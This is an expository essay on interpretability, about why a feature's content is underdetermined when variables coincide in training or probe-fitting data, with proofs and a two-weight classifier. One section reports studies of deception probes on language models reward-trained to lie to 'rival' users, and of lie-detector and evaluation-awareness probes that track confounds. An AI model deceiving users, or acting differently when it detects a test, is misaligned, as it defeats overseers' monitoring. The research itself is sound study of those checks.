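# What a neural network feature represents when several variables coincide in its training data

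## What does it mean for variables to coincide in the training data?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The input passes through a series of layers made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a new number, its activation on that input. The last layer produces the output, which for an image classifier is a label such as "cow".

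During training, a second program sets the network's weights. It runs the network on many examples with known answers, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The source of the examples is called the training distribution. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) remark that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability researchers try to find out what models learn, largely by examining activations and working out what they represent.

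A *feature* is a neuron, a direction or any other measurable part of a network's activity that researchers take to stand for something. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons' activations. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons are often hard to interpret. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, as Barez and colleagues explain. A feature *fires* on an input when the input gives it a high value.

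One common tool for finding features is the *probe*, a simple classifier that a researcher fits to the network's activations to predict a chosen variable. To build a probe for cows, the researcher runs photographs through the network, half of them with a cow, records the activations at one layer, and searches for the weighted sum that best separates the photographs with cows from those without. Fitting the probe does not change the network. If the probe then sorts new photographs well, the activations contain information that predicts whether a photograph shows a cow. But Barez and colleagues warn that the network may not use this information, and that the probe may be responding to something merely correlated with the chosen variable.

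Sometimes two variables coincide in all of a network's training data, so a feature that tracks one tracks the other equally well. Is there then any fact about which one the feature represents before the network receives an input where they no longer coincide?

### The carrier and its content

Interpretability papers use the word "feature" for two different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit nodes as features, all of which are parts of the network. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) defines a feature as the result of applying some function to the input, which makes it a property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an influential paper on how networks fit many features into few neurons, considers three definitions without settling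 on one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues trace the confusion to blurring a distinction that philosophers routinely draw between the vehicle of a representation and its content.

The vehicle, or carrier, is what we can measure, such as a particular neuron or direction. The content is what the carrier represents, and therefore what must be true for its activation to be correct. Using "feature" only for the carrier avoids confusing the two.

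In a fuel gauge, the needle is the carrier and the amount of petrol in the tank is the content. If the needle points to "full" when the tank is empty, it is wrong only because it stands for the amount of petrol. Engineers decided in advance what the needle would stand for, but nobody made that decision for a direction in the middle of a network.

Something can carry information about a thing without representing it. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets but not the ink. Yetman proposes that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays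 a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The last condition rules out the ink, since nobody navigating Toronto does anything related to ink.

### Cows on grass

The usual illustration comes from animal photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a commercial image tagger on a picture of a cow in a pasture, and it returned the tag "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a picture of a cow by the sea, its five strongest tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

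Real photo collections contain exceptions, so consider a simplified case. Suppose that in a classifier's training photographs, cows appear only on grass and grass appears only with cows. The other photographs show streets, kitchens and similar scenes. Cow and grass then *coincide*, meaning that they take the same value, yes or no, on every example that the training distribution can produce. If one feature of the classifier fires on exactly the pictures of cows on grass, what does it represent?

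Cow and grass can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations, but the training pictures contain only two of them, cow with grass and neither. If we assume the feature was right on those pictures, it should fire when both are present and stay silent when both are absent. The pictures don't determine whether it should fire on a cow without grass or on grass without a cow. Each of those two cases has two possible answers, so there are four possible readings of what the feature represents.

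| If the feature represents... | Cow on grass | Neither | Cow on a beach | Empty meadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | fire | silent | fire | silent |
| grass | fire | silent | silent | fire |
| both together | fire | silent | silent | silent |
| either one | fire | silent | fire | fire |

The right-hand columns contain the *conflict inputs*, on which the candidate variables take different values. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) calls this kind of task "underspecified", where object and background follow a similar pattern in the training data and recognising either is often enough to get the label right.

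The number of readings grows very fast. With *n* yes/no variables there are 2^*n* combinations. If all *n* coincide, training covers the combination in which every variable is present and the one in which every variable is absent, and leaves 2^*n* − 2 open. Each open combination can go either way, so the number of readings is

2^(2^*n* − 2).

This gives the 4 readings in the table for *n* = 2, 64 for *n* = 3, and 16,384 for *n* = 4.

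*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem with three variables that coincide. The task is to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are also smaller, at the top left or bottom right. A classifier can therefore sort the images by shape, by size (counting white pixels) or by location. Those are the three of the 64 readings that a person would think of. Most of the others are awkward, such as "star-shaped, or else both large and in a star's corner", but the formula counts all logical possibilities equally. It also undercounts, because it covers only the variables that somebody has listed. A photograph of a cow on grass, for example, also contains a certain shade of green, a horizon and perhaps a fence.

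A neuron that responds to cats in some pictures and to cars in others is a different case, because we can see both responses in the training pictures. In the cow and grass example, no training picture shows one without the other.

### Firing on an empty meadow

The table shows what the feature *ought* to do on each reading. Its disposition is what it *would* do on a given input, whether or not that input ever occurs, and this may differ from what it ought to do. For example, a feature could represent cows and still be disposed to fire on bare grass, in which case firing there would be a mistake.

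Suppose a researcher runs the classifier on a photograph of an empty meadow and the feature fires. The measured activation is the same whether the feature represents grass or cow, but the diagnosis differs. If it represents grass, the feature has correctly detected grass, and the fault lies in later layers that turn grass into the answer "cow". If it represents cow, the feature itself is faulty because it has mistakenly detected a cow. This is a case of misrepresentation, which philosophers expect any theory of content to allow for.

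In Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), the optics researcher Janelle Shane describes how Microsoft's image tagger reported sheep in green, treeless landscapes that contained none. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which sorts the mistakes image classifiers make on a standard collection of photographs, calls this kind of error a spurious correlation. The model predicts a class because the picture shows something that often accompanies it, although the object itself is absent. For instance, a model may answer "ski" when a picture shows a ski mask and the Alps but no skis. For the best models examined, such errors made up as much as 15% of the mistakes on man-made objects.

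Both works judge the network's output, for which the standard is clear. Human labellers attached the word "sheep" to photographs of sheep, so the answer "sheep" is wrong for a photograph of an empty hillside. A feature inside the network has no word attached to it, so we can't conclude from the wrong output that the feature was wrong too.

### Accident, nature and necessity

Variables can coincide because of how people collected the examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The token and pneumonia were strongly correlated but did not coincide perfectly. The correlation came from the choice of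 hospitals rather than from the disease itself, so a different choice would have weakened it.

The link between cows and grass is less accidental than that. Cows graze, so they are mostly found where grass grows, and even an unbiased photographer would mostly photograph them on grass. Geirhos and colleagues observe that many such opportunities for error come from natural relationships, and that a much larger dataset does not remove them. Only an unusual or staged picture separates the variables, but such pictures are possible, since a cow can wander onto a beach and a meadow can be empty. When the source of inputs changes so that cases like these begin to appear, the change is called a *distribution shift*.

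Some variables coincide by necessity. A closed figure with straight sides has three angles exactly when it has three sides, so "triangular" and "trilateral" apply to the same figures in every possible situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls claims necessarily equivalent when they are true in all the same possible worlds, or ways things could have been. For variables like these, nothing could fit the two right-hand columns of the table. No conflict input is possible, and the four readings give the same result for every input a network could receive.

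Philosophers dispute whether properties that necessarily coincide, such as triangularity and trilaterality, are distinct. On the modal theory they are the same property, so a feature that represents triangularity also represents trilaterality. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued against this theory with an imagined machine whose output, he held, is caused by a thing's being a triangle and not by its being a trilateral. In *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, Marshall (2022) argues that Sober's argument fails. The dispute doesn't affect variables such as cow and grass, because everyone agrees that they are different properties.

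### The network's data and the researcher's data

A coincidence in the training distribution is present while the network learns its weights. Variables can also coincide in the *fitting data*, the examples a researcher later uses to fit or label a probe. Even if a network trained on cows in all kinds of places, a researcher who fits a cow probe using only photographs of cows in pastures may get a direction that tracks grass.

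In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can detect an object when its fitting data contain no examples of that object. They took a widely used image network and fitted probes for 148 kinds of object, each with 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not. They then collected pictures that a probe had wrongly classed as positive, such as pictures without a horse that the horse probe had classed as containing one, and used these as the positive examples for a second probe, which therefore had no horses in its fitting data. On fresh test pictures, where guessing would score 50%, the ordinary probes averaged 81% and the probes fitted without the object averaged 74%. The two probes' directions were also similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions), compared with 0.44 between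 the probes for sink and toilet. Some of this similarity follows from the design, since the second probe's positive examples were the first probe's errors. Even so, a probe can score well on an object without any examples of it, so its accuracy is poor evidence that it has found a feature for that object.

If the variables coincide in the pictures used to fit a probe, a researcher can use more varied pictures to fit a better one without changing the network. If they coincide in the network's own training data, more varied pictures can show how the feature responds to inputs where the variables differ, but those pictures had no influence on how the feature formed.

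### Not knowing the content, and there being none to know

Someone who can't say whether the feature represents cow or grass may be ignorant of the answer, or there may be no fact about which one it represents. The second case is called *indeterminacy*. More evidence can resolve ignorance but not indeterminacy, because in the second case there is no fact to discover.

Any uncertainty about a feature's dispositions, meaning how it would respond to different inputs, is only a lack of knowledge. The weights are fixed once training ends, and they determine how the feature would respond to a picture of an empty meadow, even if nobody ever shows the network one. A researcher can find out by running the network on such a picture.

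A feature's content is harder to identify. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. A researcher could know all the weights, the training photographs and the feature's response to every possible image, and still wonder whether firing on the meadow was a mistake. Anyone who thinks this question has an answer needs to explain which fact determines it.

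Adding data does not obviously settle what a feature represents. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes training data with cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could sort these pictures by animal and another by background, and both would be perfect on the training data. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to settle which rule the engineers want, and so which classifier to keep, but it does not follow that a feature in either classifier had a definite content before the picture was added. The engineers' intentions are a doubtful guide for the same reason. Geirhos and colleagues say that which rule counts as the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and we would need a further argument to show that the beholder's intention determines what the feature represents.

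If what the feature represents is indeterminate, it may be only partly so. It may be a fact that the feature does not represent tractors, which were never present when it fired, even if there is no fact about whether it represents cows or grass.

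## Why can the data on which variables coincide not tell them apart?

A short proof shows that neither more photographs nor a better statistic can reveal whether the feature represents cow or grass, as long as the photographs come from the same source.

### Equal distributions

Call the two candidate variables *A* and *B*. For a photograph *x*, let *A*(*x*) be 1 if it shows a cow and 0 if it doesn't, let *B*(*x*) be the same for grass, and let *F*(*x*) be the feature's activation. To check whether the feature tracks cows, a researcher records the triple (*x*, *F*(*x*), *A*(*x*)) for each photograph. To check whether it tracks grass, she records (*x*, *F*(*x*), *B*(*x*)). If *A* and *B* coincide, then *A*(*x*) = *B*(*x*) for every photograph that the distribution can produce, so the two triples are identical for each photograph. How often each photograph turns up has nothing to do with which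 variable she records. It follows that

P(*x*, *F*, *A*) = P(*x*, *F*, *B*).

In words, the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every possible triple, is the same whether the last entry is cow or grass.

Any measure of how well the feature tracks a variable is calculated from this distribution, or from a sample of it, so it gives the same result for both variables. If the activation has a correlation of 0.93 with cow, it has a correlation of 0.93 with grass. Mutual information, which measures in bits how much can be learned about one quantity from another, is also the same for both. If half of the photographs show a cow on grass and the feature fires on exactly those, it carries one bit of information about cow and the same bit about grass.

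Probes have the same problem, because the fitting procedure receives the same activations and the same answers whether the researcher calls her labels "cow" or "grass". It therefore returns the same weighted sum with the same accuracy. Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples, but if those come from the same source, they contain no conflict inputs either.

The proof concerns the labels, not the pictures. A cow and the grass beneath it occupy different pixels, so a network could respond to one and not the other. A researcher could test which one a feature responds to by painting the cow out of a photograph and checking whether the feature still fires. But the edited photograph would be a conflict input, which the training distribution could not have produced.

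### Equal gradients

Perhaps the way the network learned could separate the variables even if its finished activations can't. Imagine two teams of engineers with the same photographs. One team labels them by whether they show a cow, and the other by whether they show grass. Each team trains a network to reduce the loss, which is the average penalty for wrong answers. For the cow team the loss is

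*L*_A(*w*) = average over *x* of *penalty*(*N*(*x*; *w*), *A*(*x*)),

where *w* stands for all the weights and *N*(*x*; *w*) is the network's output on photograph *x* with those weights. The grass team's loss has *B*(*x*) in place of *A*(*x*). Since the two are equal on every photograph, every term in the average is the same, and so *L*_A(*w*) = *L*_B(*w*) for every possible setting of the weights.

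Two functions that agree everywhere also have the same slope everywhere. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each weight, and the training program uses it to update the network:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

Now suppose both teams use the same seed, so that they start from the same random weights, and go through the photographs in the same order. Their networks are identical before the first update. If they are identical before an update, they have the same gradient and so are identical after it. By induction, the finished networks have exactly the same weights. This is also true of more elaborate training methods. Those that keep running averages of past gradients, for example, compute the same averages for both networks.

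This result requires only that the labels agree on the photographs the teams used, even if the source could have produced one on which they differ. Rounding can differ slightly between two runs on the same hardware, but that can also happen when both runs use cow labels.

So the cow team and the grass team end up with identical weights. Any fact about a feature that depends only on the photographs, the labels' values, the gradients and the weights is the same for both. If the feature represents cows in one network and grass in the other, the difference must come from something else, such as what the engineers intended. This is a problem for theories that derive a feature's content from its training history.

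Networks trained on these photographs could still respond to different parts of the picture if they started from different seeds. The seed would explain the difference, since changing the label from cow to grass has no effect on the trained network.

### Copying an activation from one run into another

Researchers can intervene on a network as well as observe it. In an *interchange intervention*, a researcher runs the network on a source input and records the feature's activation. She then runs the network on a base input, replaces the feature's activation with the recorded one, and lets the later layers compute from it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods meant to identify the computation inside a network, describes this as fixing a feature to the value it would have if the model were processing a different input.

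The result is informative only when compared with a hypothesis's prediction. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the hypothesis is a high-level causal model, a small diagram of variables with rules for how they determine one another. The researcher makes the corresponding change in the diagram and works out what the output should be. If the network gives the same output, *MIB* counts this as evidence for the hypothesis.

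This doesn't separate cow from grass. Suppose the classifier also reports whether a photograph was taken by day or at night, the base is a street at night, and the source is a cow on grass by day. On the cow hypothesis, the feature carries whether there is a cow, and the last layer combines this with the time of day, which another part of the network carries. On the grass hypothesis, the feature carries whether there is grass, and the later layers answer "cow" whenever there is. On both hypotheses, the output after the copy should be "cow, night".

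The same holds for every pair of training photographs. Let *s* be the source, *b* the base, *R*(*b*) everything else that comes from the base under the hypothesis, and *g* the rule that combines the source's value with *R*(*b*). The predicted output is *g*(*A*(*s*), *R*(*b*)) under the cow hypothesis and *g*(*B*(*s*), *R*(*b*)) under the grass hypothesis, and these are equal because *A*(*s*) = *B*(*s*). The base must also come from the training distribution, because *R*(*b*) may include cow or grass if another part of the network also carries it.

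Researchers usually sum up such experiments in one number. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which asks whether these methods single out one explanation of a network, defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as an average over all pairs of inputs. With *n* possible inputs, it is

(1/*n*²) × the number of pairs (*b*, *s*) on which the diagram and the network give the same output.

The two diagrams predict the same output on each pair, and the network's measured output doesn't depend on which hypothesis is being tested. So both hypotheses get the same score, whether that is 100% or 60%.

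A high score therefore applies only to the inputs used to compute it. The method in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) divides the inputs into those where a hypothesis predicts the results of interchange interventions well and those where it predicts them badly. It then looks for whatever distinguishes the two groups, which may be a variable that the hypothesis left out. This can't help with cow and grass unless some inputs contain one without the other, because the two hypotheses succeed or fail together on all other inputs.

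### When the network carries the variables in separate parts

An exception arises when a researcher combines activations from two photographs in the training distribution. Suppose one part of the network responds to cows and a separate part responds to grass. On every training photograph, both parts are on or both are off. If the researcher copies only the cow part's activations from a photograph of a cow on grass into the network's run on a photograph of a street, the cow part is on while the grass part stays off, a state that no training photograph produces.

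The output now depends on how the later layers use the two parts. There are four possibilities when the base has neither cow nor grass and the source has both.

| If the answer "cow" requires... | Copy only the cow part | Copy only the grass part |
|---|---|---|
| the cow part | "cow" | no "cow" |
| the grass part | no "cow" | "cow" |
| both parts | no "cow" | no "cow" |
| at least one part | "cow" | "cow" |

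Every row is different, so the two experiments together show which rule the later layers follow. The hypotheses here are about two different parts, and the researcher can change one without changing the other. This is consistent with the earlier argument, which was about two descriptions of a single part.

Sometimes she has to control both parts at once. If the grass part lies in a later layer and gets some of its value from the cow part, copying the cow part will change the grass part too. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) gives an example of how controlling one variable at a time can hide a difference. The example works like a machine with two switches and some random inputs, each of which is on with probability *p*. The second switch normally comes on only if the first is on. In one version of the machine, the output requires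 both switches, and in the other it requires only the second. The two versions behave identically if we just watch them, or if we force one switch on or off and leave the other alone. But if we force the first switch off and the second on, the output never comes on in the first version and comes on with probability *p*² in the second.

Even a successful experiment of this kind shows only which part the output depends on. We called one of the parts "the cow part", but the training photographs don't justify that name, because both parts fire on exactly the same ones. If the output depends on that part alone, we still have to ask whether it represents cow or grass, as we did with the original feature. And since the network was never in the mixed state during training, training never corrected how the later layers respond to it.

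### Variables that almost coincide

Real variables rarely coincide perfectly. If cow and grass differ on 0.1% of photographs, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains no conflict input is

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37.

Suppose cow and grass disagree in one photograph in 1,000. More than a third of random samples of 1,000 photographs would then contain no disagreement. A 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 3,000 photographs, or in general about three divided by the rate of disagreement. Even then, a single disagreement is too little to measure much. A probe that tracks cow perfectly is still right about grass on 99.9% of photographs, and ordinary errors can easily hide a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

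A researcher could find that the variables coincide perfectly in her sample even though the network's training data separated them. A million training photographs would contain around 1,000 conflict inputs. The usual loss for classifiers gives very little gradient on examples that the network already gets right with confidence, so once it has learned the easy photographs, those 1,000 can have a disproportionate influence on the weights. If even one label differs, the equal-gradient result no longer guarantees identical weights, because a small difference in an early update can grow over later ones.

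In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) measured what happens to probes of language model activations when two variables agree on 90% of the fitting data. Klein reports each probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Among all pairs of one input with the variable and one without it, the AUROC is the share in which the probe gives the higher score to the input with the variable, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

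A perfect AUROC does not show that a score depends only on the intended variable. Klein compares a score equal to the target *T* with a score equal to *T* + *αN*, where *N* is some other variable and *α* is between 0 and 1. If *α* = 0.5, inputs with the target score 1 or 1.5 and inputs without it score 0 or 0.5, so every input with the target still ranks above every input without it. Both scores have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when *N* changes. Even a perfect ranking on conflict inputs therefore doesn't rule out some dependence on *N*.

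In one of Klein's tests, the probes were meant to measure how a restaurant review rated the service, and the other variable was its rating of the food. For one model, Klein took the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's and gave them reviews in which only the opinion of the food had changed. The service score moved by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. For probes on the same model that told surgeons' biographies from nurses', changing only the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap. When the two variables were uncorrelated in the fitting data, the shift in a consistent direction mostly disappeared, though less completely for the restaurant reviews. These figures include only edits judged clean by two language models, which accepted only 41% of those for the restaurant reviews.

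### A truth probe that may track the prescribed answer

Several groups have proposed detecting deception by fitting a probe that reads the truth from a language model's activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that when variables coincide in the data used to fit such a probe, it can do worse than guessing on a model that has learned to deceive. A below-chance score is therefore not enough to show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

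The experiment uses a simple game in which the model's instructions state a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the meaning of the letters changes on every trial so that neither is tied to one value.

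Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which is the answer the model must give under the rules of the game. On ally trials these are always equal, so a researcher who fits a probe on those trials gets the same probe whether she uses the true bit or the prescribed answer as the label. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing". It is the same equality of distributions as in the cow and grass example.

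On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so swapping the labels turns every pair the probe ranked correctly into one it ranked wrongly, and vice versa. A probe with an AUROC of *a* for the truth therefore has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer. For example, a probe that scores 0.1 for the truth scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu confirmed that the two AUROCs sum to one on 751 combinations of model set-up and layer, with a largest error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. As the paper points out, this only checks the software, because the identity follows from the labels.

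For the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an openly available language model, by rewarding it for playing the game well. In the evaluation, the trained model lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. A score of 0.006 means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed, as we would expect from a probe that tracks the prescribed answer. If the activations had contained no information about the bit, the score should have been around 0.5.

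The mixed probe also had about twice as many examples as the ally probe, roughly 700 compared with 350, and some of them were rival trials labelled with the truth. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the result shows that a linear probe can recover the truth, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. In four of the reward-trained set-ups, the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59, so the mixed probe was not simply the ally probe reversed, which would give a similarity of −1.

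The ally trials don't necessarily make the probe fail this way. Results for four of the reward-trained models show how much the outcome can vary.

| Model and its behaviour towards rivals | Truth AUROC, fitted on ally trials | Truth AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, always lies | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, always lies | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives the same answer whatever the bit | 0.815 | 1.000 |
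| Mistral-7B, gives the same answer whatever the bit | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The two Llama models started from the same weights and played the same game. Their training differed only in the size of the updates and the number of examples per update. For all four models, the data used to fit the probe supported "truth" and "prescribed answer" equally well, but on rival trials the probe ranked the truth backwards for two models and mostly correctly for the other two. The result also varies between layers of the same network. In one Gemma run, the ally probe ranked rival trials well in the earlier layers, began to reverse around layer 26 of 42, and scored 0.000 from layer 29 on.

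In a second experiment, two probes gave conflicting results on the same activations. Jayabahu took Llama-3.1-8B without any reward training and instructed it to deceive rivals, using 15 different wordings. Here the model answered with the bit itself instead of a coded letter. An ally probe refitted for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while one fitted once on a reference wording and kept frozen for the other 14 stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For the wording with the largest gap, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000 on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

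The frozen probe could still read the truth from the activations on which the refitted probe failed, so that failure does not by itself show that the wording had changed how the model represented the truth. Freezing is not always the better method, though. Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game with a stated bit to a version where the model had to infer the bit. Their scores fell as low as 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma model, while probes refitted for that version reached 1.000.

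The same paper also covers variables that agree often but not always. Many deception probes use fitting data in which the researcher tells the model to be honest in half of the cases and to deceive in the other half. The label is the instruction, but the variable of interest is whether the model lied. On trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, the two agree in a share of cases equal to

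½ × [(1 − *h*) + *d*],

where *h* is how often the model lies when told to be honest and *d* is how often it lies when told to deceive. A fully obedient model gives 100%. An instructed Llama model that lied 11.8% and 68.8% of the time gives 78.5%. To find 25 cases where the labels disagree, a researcher needs about 500 trials if they agree 95% of the time and 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time. If they always agree, no number of trials is enough.

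Jayabahu notes that the results come from a single game with one-character answers, and that some records of the probes' fitting runs are incomplete. The most important limit is that the model's instructions state the bit, so a perfect probe may be reading a copy of the input rather than something the model has worked out. In the version where an instructed Gemma model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe scored at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which counts against simple copying. But none of the models tested on that version lied reliably. The model also may not use a bit that a probe can read. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Jayabahu doesn't claim that coincidence explains the failures of truth probes that other groups have reported, only that a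 score below chance is not enough to show that the model no longer represents the truth.

### Lie detectors and test detectors

Published lie detectors have similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three language models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant.

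On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes separated true from false answers fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the true answers came after an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and all the false ones came after an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction alone. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this coincidence by putting both kinds of answer after the instruction to play a character. The AUROC of one probe, which reads the activations when the model answers the question "Did you lie?", then fell from 0.901 to 0.328, while another's barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

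They then looked for variables that the probes might be tracking instead of truth, and for each one built a test set in which it was opposed to truth. In the set for obedience, the model was told to give its answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets, which broke the instruction, and the wrong answer was in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 for truth, which suggests that they were largely tracking whether the answer followed the instruction. The exception scored 0.956, but it had ranked answers almost entirely backwards in other tests.

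The team also fitted their own probe, adding examples in which the instructions required a wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the obedience test and 0.976 when both kinds of answer followed the character's instruction. The first result was expected because the fitting data had separated truth from obedience. The second is more impressive, but von Klinski and colleagues expect that further confounding variables remain. On one of the other models, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all their tests for specific confounders but scored only 0.171 when both kinds of answer followed the character's instruction.

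Probes for *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, face the same difficulty. Researchers typically fit them on questions from standard benchmarks and messages from real users. Benchmark questions, unlike users' messages, tend to have a rigid format, such as multiple choice. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated purpose from format by having a language model rewrite users' messages as benchmark questions. A probe fitted in the usual way classed 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of the conversational prompts used to represent tests without the benchmark format. A probe fitted on all four combinations of purpose and format classed only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as tests, and all of the conversational prompts.

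This shows that the usual probe relied on format, but it is less clear that the new one tracks whether the model is being tested. All the examples of ordinary use, including the rewritten ones, came from one collection of users' messages, and all the test examples came from other collections. Purpose therefore still coincided with the source of the text, even though it no longer coincided with format. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the data are stand-ins and does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

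### An ambiguous probe and an ambiguous feature

The direction a probe finds depends on the researcher's choice of examples, as with the cow probe fitted only on pastures, so these studies don't show that the networks' own features are ambiguous. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 evaluation-awareness directions for each of several models by varying only the wording that marked a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. Across four sizes of one model family, 21 of the wordings made evaluation awareness appear to increase with size and 15 made it appear to decrease. The models were the same throughout, so the conflicting trends can't all be facts about them. Noël presents this as a finding about the measurement method and leaves open whether models represent being evaluated. Klein likewise says that the restaurant and biography results concern what a score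 tracks in the text, not what the model computes with it.

In Jayabahu's game, truth and the prescribed answer coincided only in the trials used to fit the ally probe. The reward-trained models encountered both allies and rivals during training and earned the most by telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, so their own training data separated the two variables. Such a model could have one feature for the true bit and another for the answer it is about to give, each with a definite content, while the probe's direction mixes them or follows whichever is easier to read at that layer.

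The cow classifier, however, learned its feature from images in which cows always appeared on grass. The variables coincided during training, so the equal-gradient result applies to the network itself and not just to a probe fitted afterwards.

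## What do networks learn when variables coincide?

Training on cow labels produces the same network as training on grass labels, so the labels can't determine how it will respond to a cow on a beach. A classifier with only two weights can show what else might determine the response.

### A classifier with two weights

Let each input be a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*), where *a* is +1 if there is a cow and −1 if there isn't, and *b* is the same for grass. In training, *a* and *b* both always equal the label *y*, which is +1 for "cow" and −1 for "no cow". The classifier computes the score

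*s* = *w*_a × *a* + *w*_b × *b*

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. With the usual loss for classifiers, each update adds to a weight

step size × *p* × *y* × the input which that weight multiplies,

where *p* is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong answer. In training, *y* × *a* and *y* × *b* are both 1. So both weights grow by the same amount at every update, and their difference, *w*_a − *w*_b, never changes.

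A cow without grass is the conflict input (1, −1). The classifier's score for it is *w*_a − *w*_b, which training can't change, so the random starting weights determine its answer.

| Set-up | Starting weights (*w*_a, *w*_b) | Trained weights | Score for cow with grass | Score for cow without grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 0.3, −0.1 | 3.2, 2.8 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Second seed | −0.2, 0.1 | 2.85, 3.15 | 6.0 | −0.3 |
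| *a* multiplied by 3 | 0, 0 | 1.8, 0.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| First seed with weight decay | 0.3, −0.1 | 1.96, 1.96 | 3.9 | 0.00002 |

The first two classifiers fit the training data equally well, but only the first labels a cow on a beach as "cow". If both starting weights are drawn from the same distribution, the network will follow *a* for half of all seeds and *b* for the other half.

In the third row, *a* takes the values +3 and −3, as if we had measured it in feet instead of yards. Each update to *w*_a is then three times as large as the update to *w*_b, so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 3 to 1. On the conflict input, now (3, −1), the score is 3 × 1.8 − 0.6 = 4.8, and the classifier clearly follows *a*. Other starting weights would only delay this, because training keeps *w*_a − 3*w*_b fixed while both weights keep growing. The labels still fit *b* as well as they did before,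 since we changed only the scale of *a*.

The last row adds *weight decay*, a common training method that shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each update. The part of the update that comes from the labels still cancels out of *w*_a − *w*_b, but the shrinking doesn't. If the fraction is a thousandth, a difference of 0.4 falls to about 0.00002 after 10,000 updates. The classifier still follows *a*, but the difference is so small that the slightest noise could reverse its answer, so in effect it gives both variables equal weight. When *a* is three times as large, weight decay erases the influence of the starting weights and leaves the ratio of 3 to 1, so every seed ends up following *a*.

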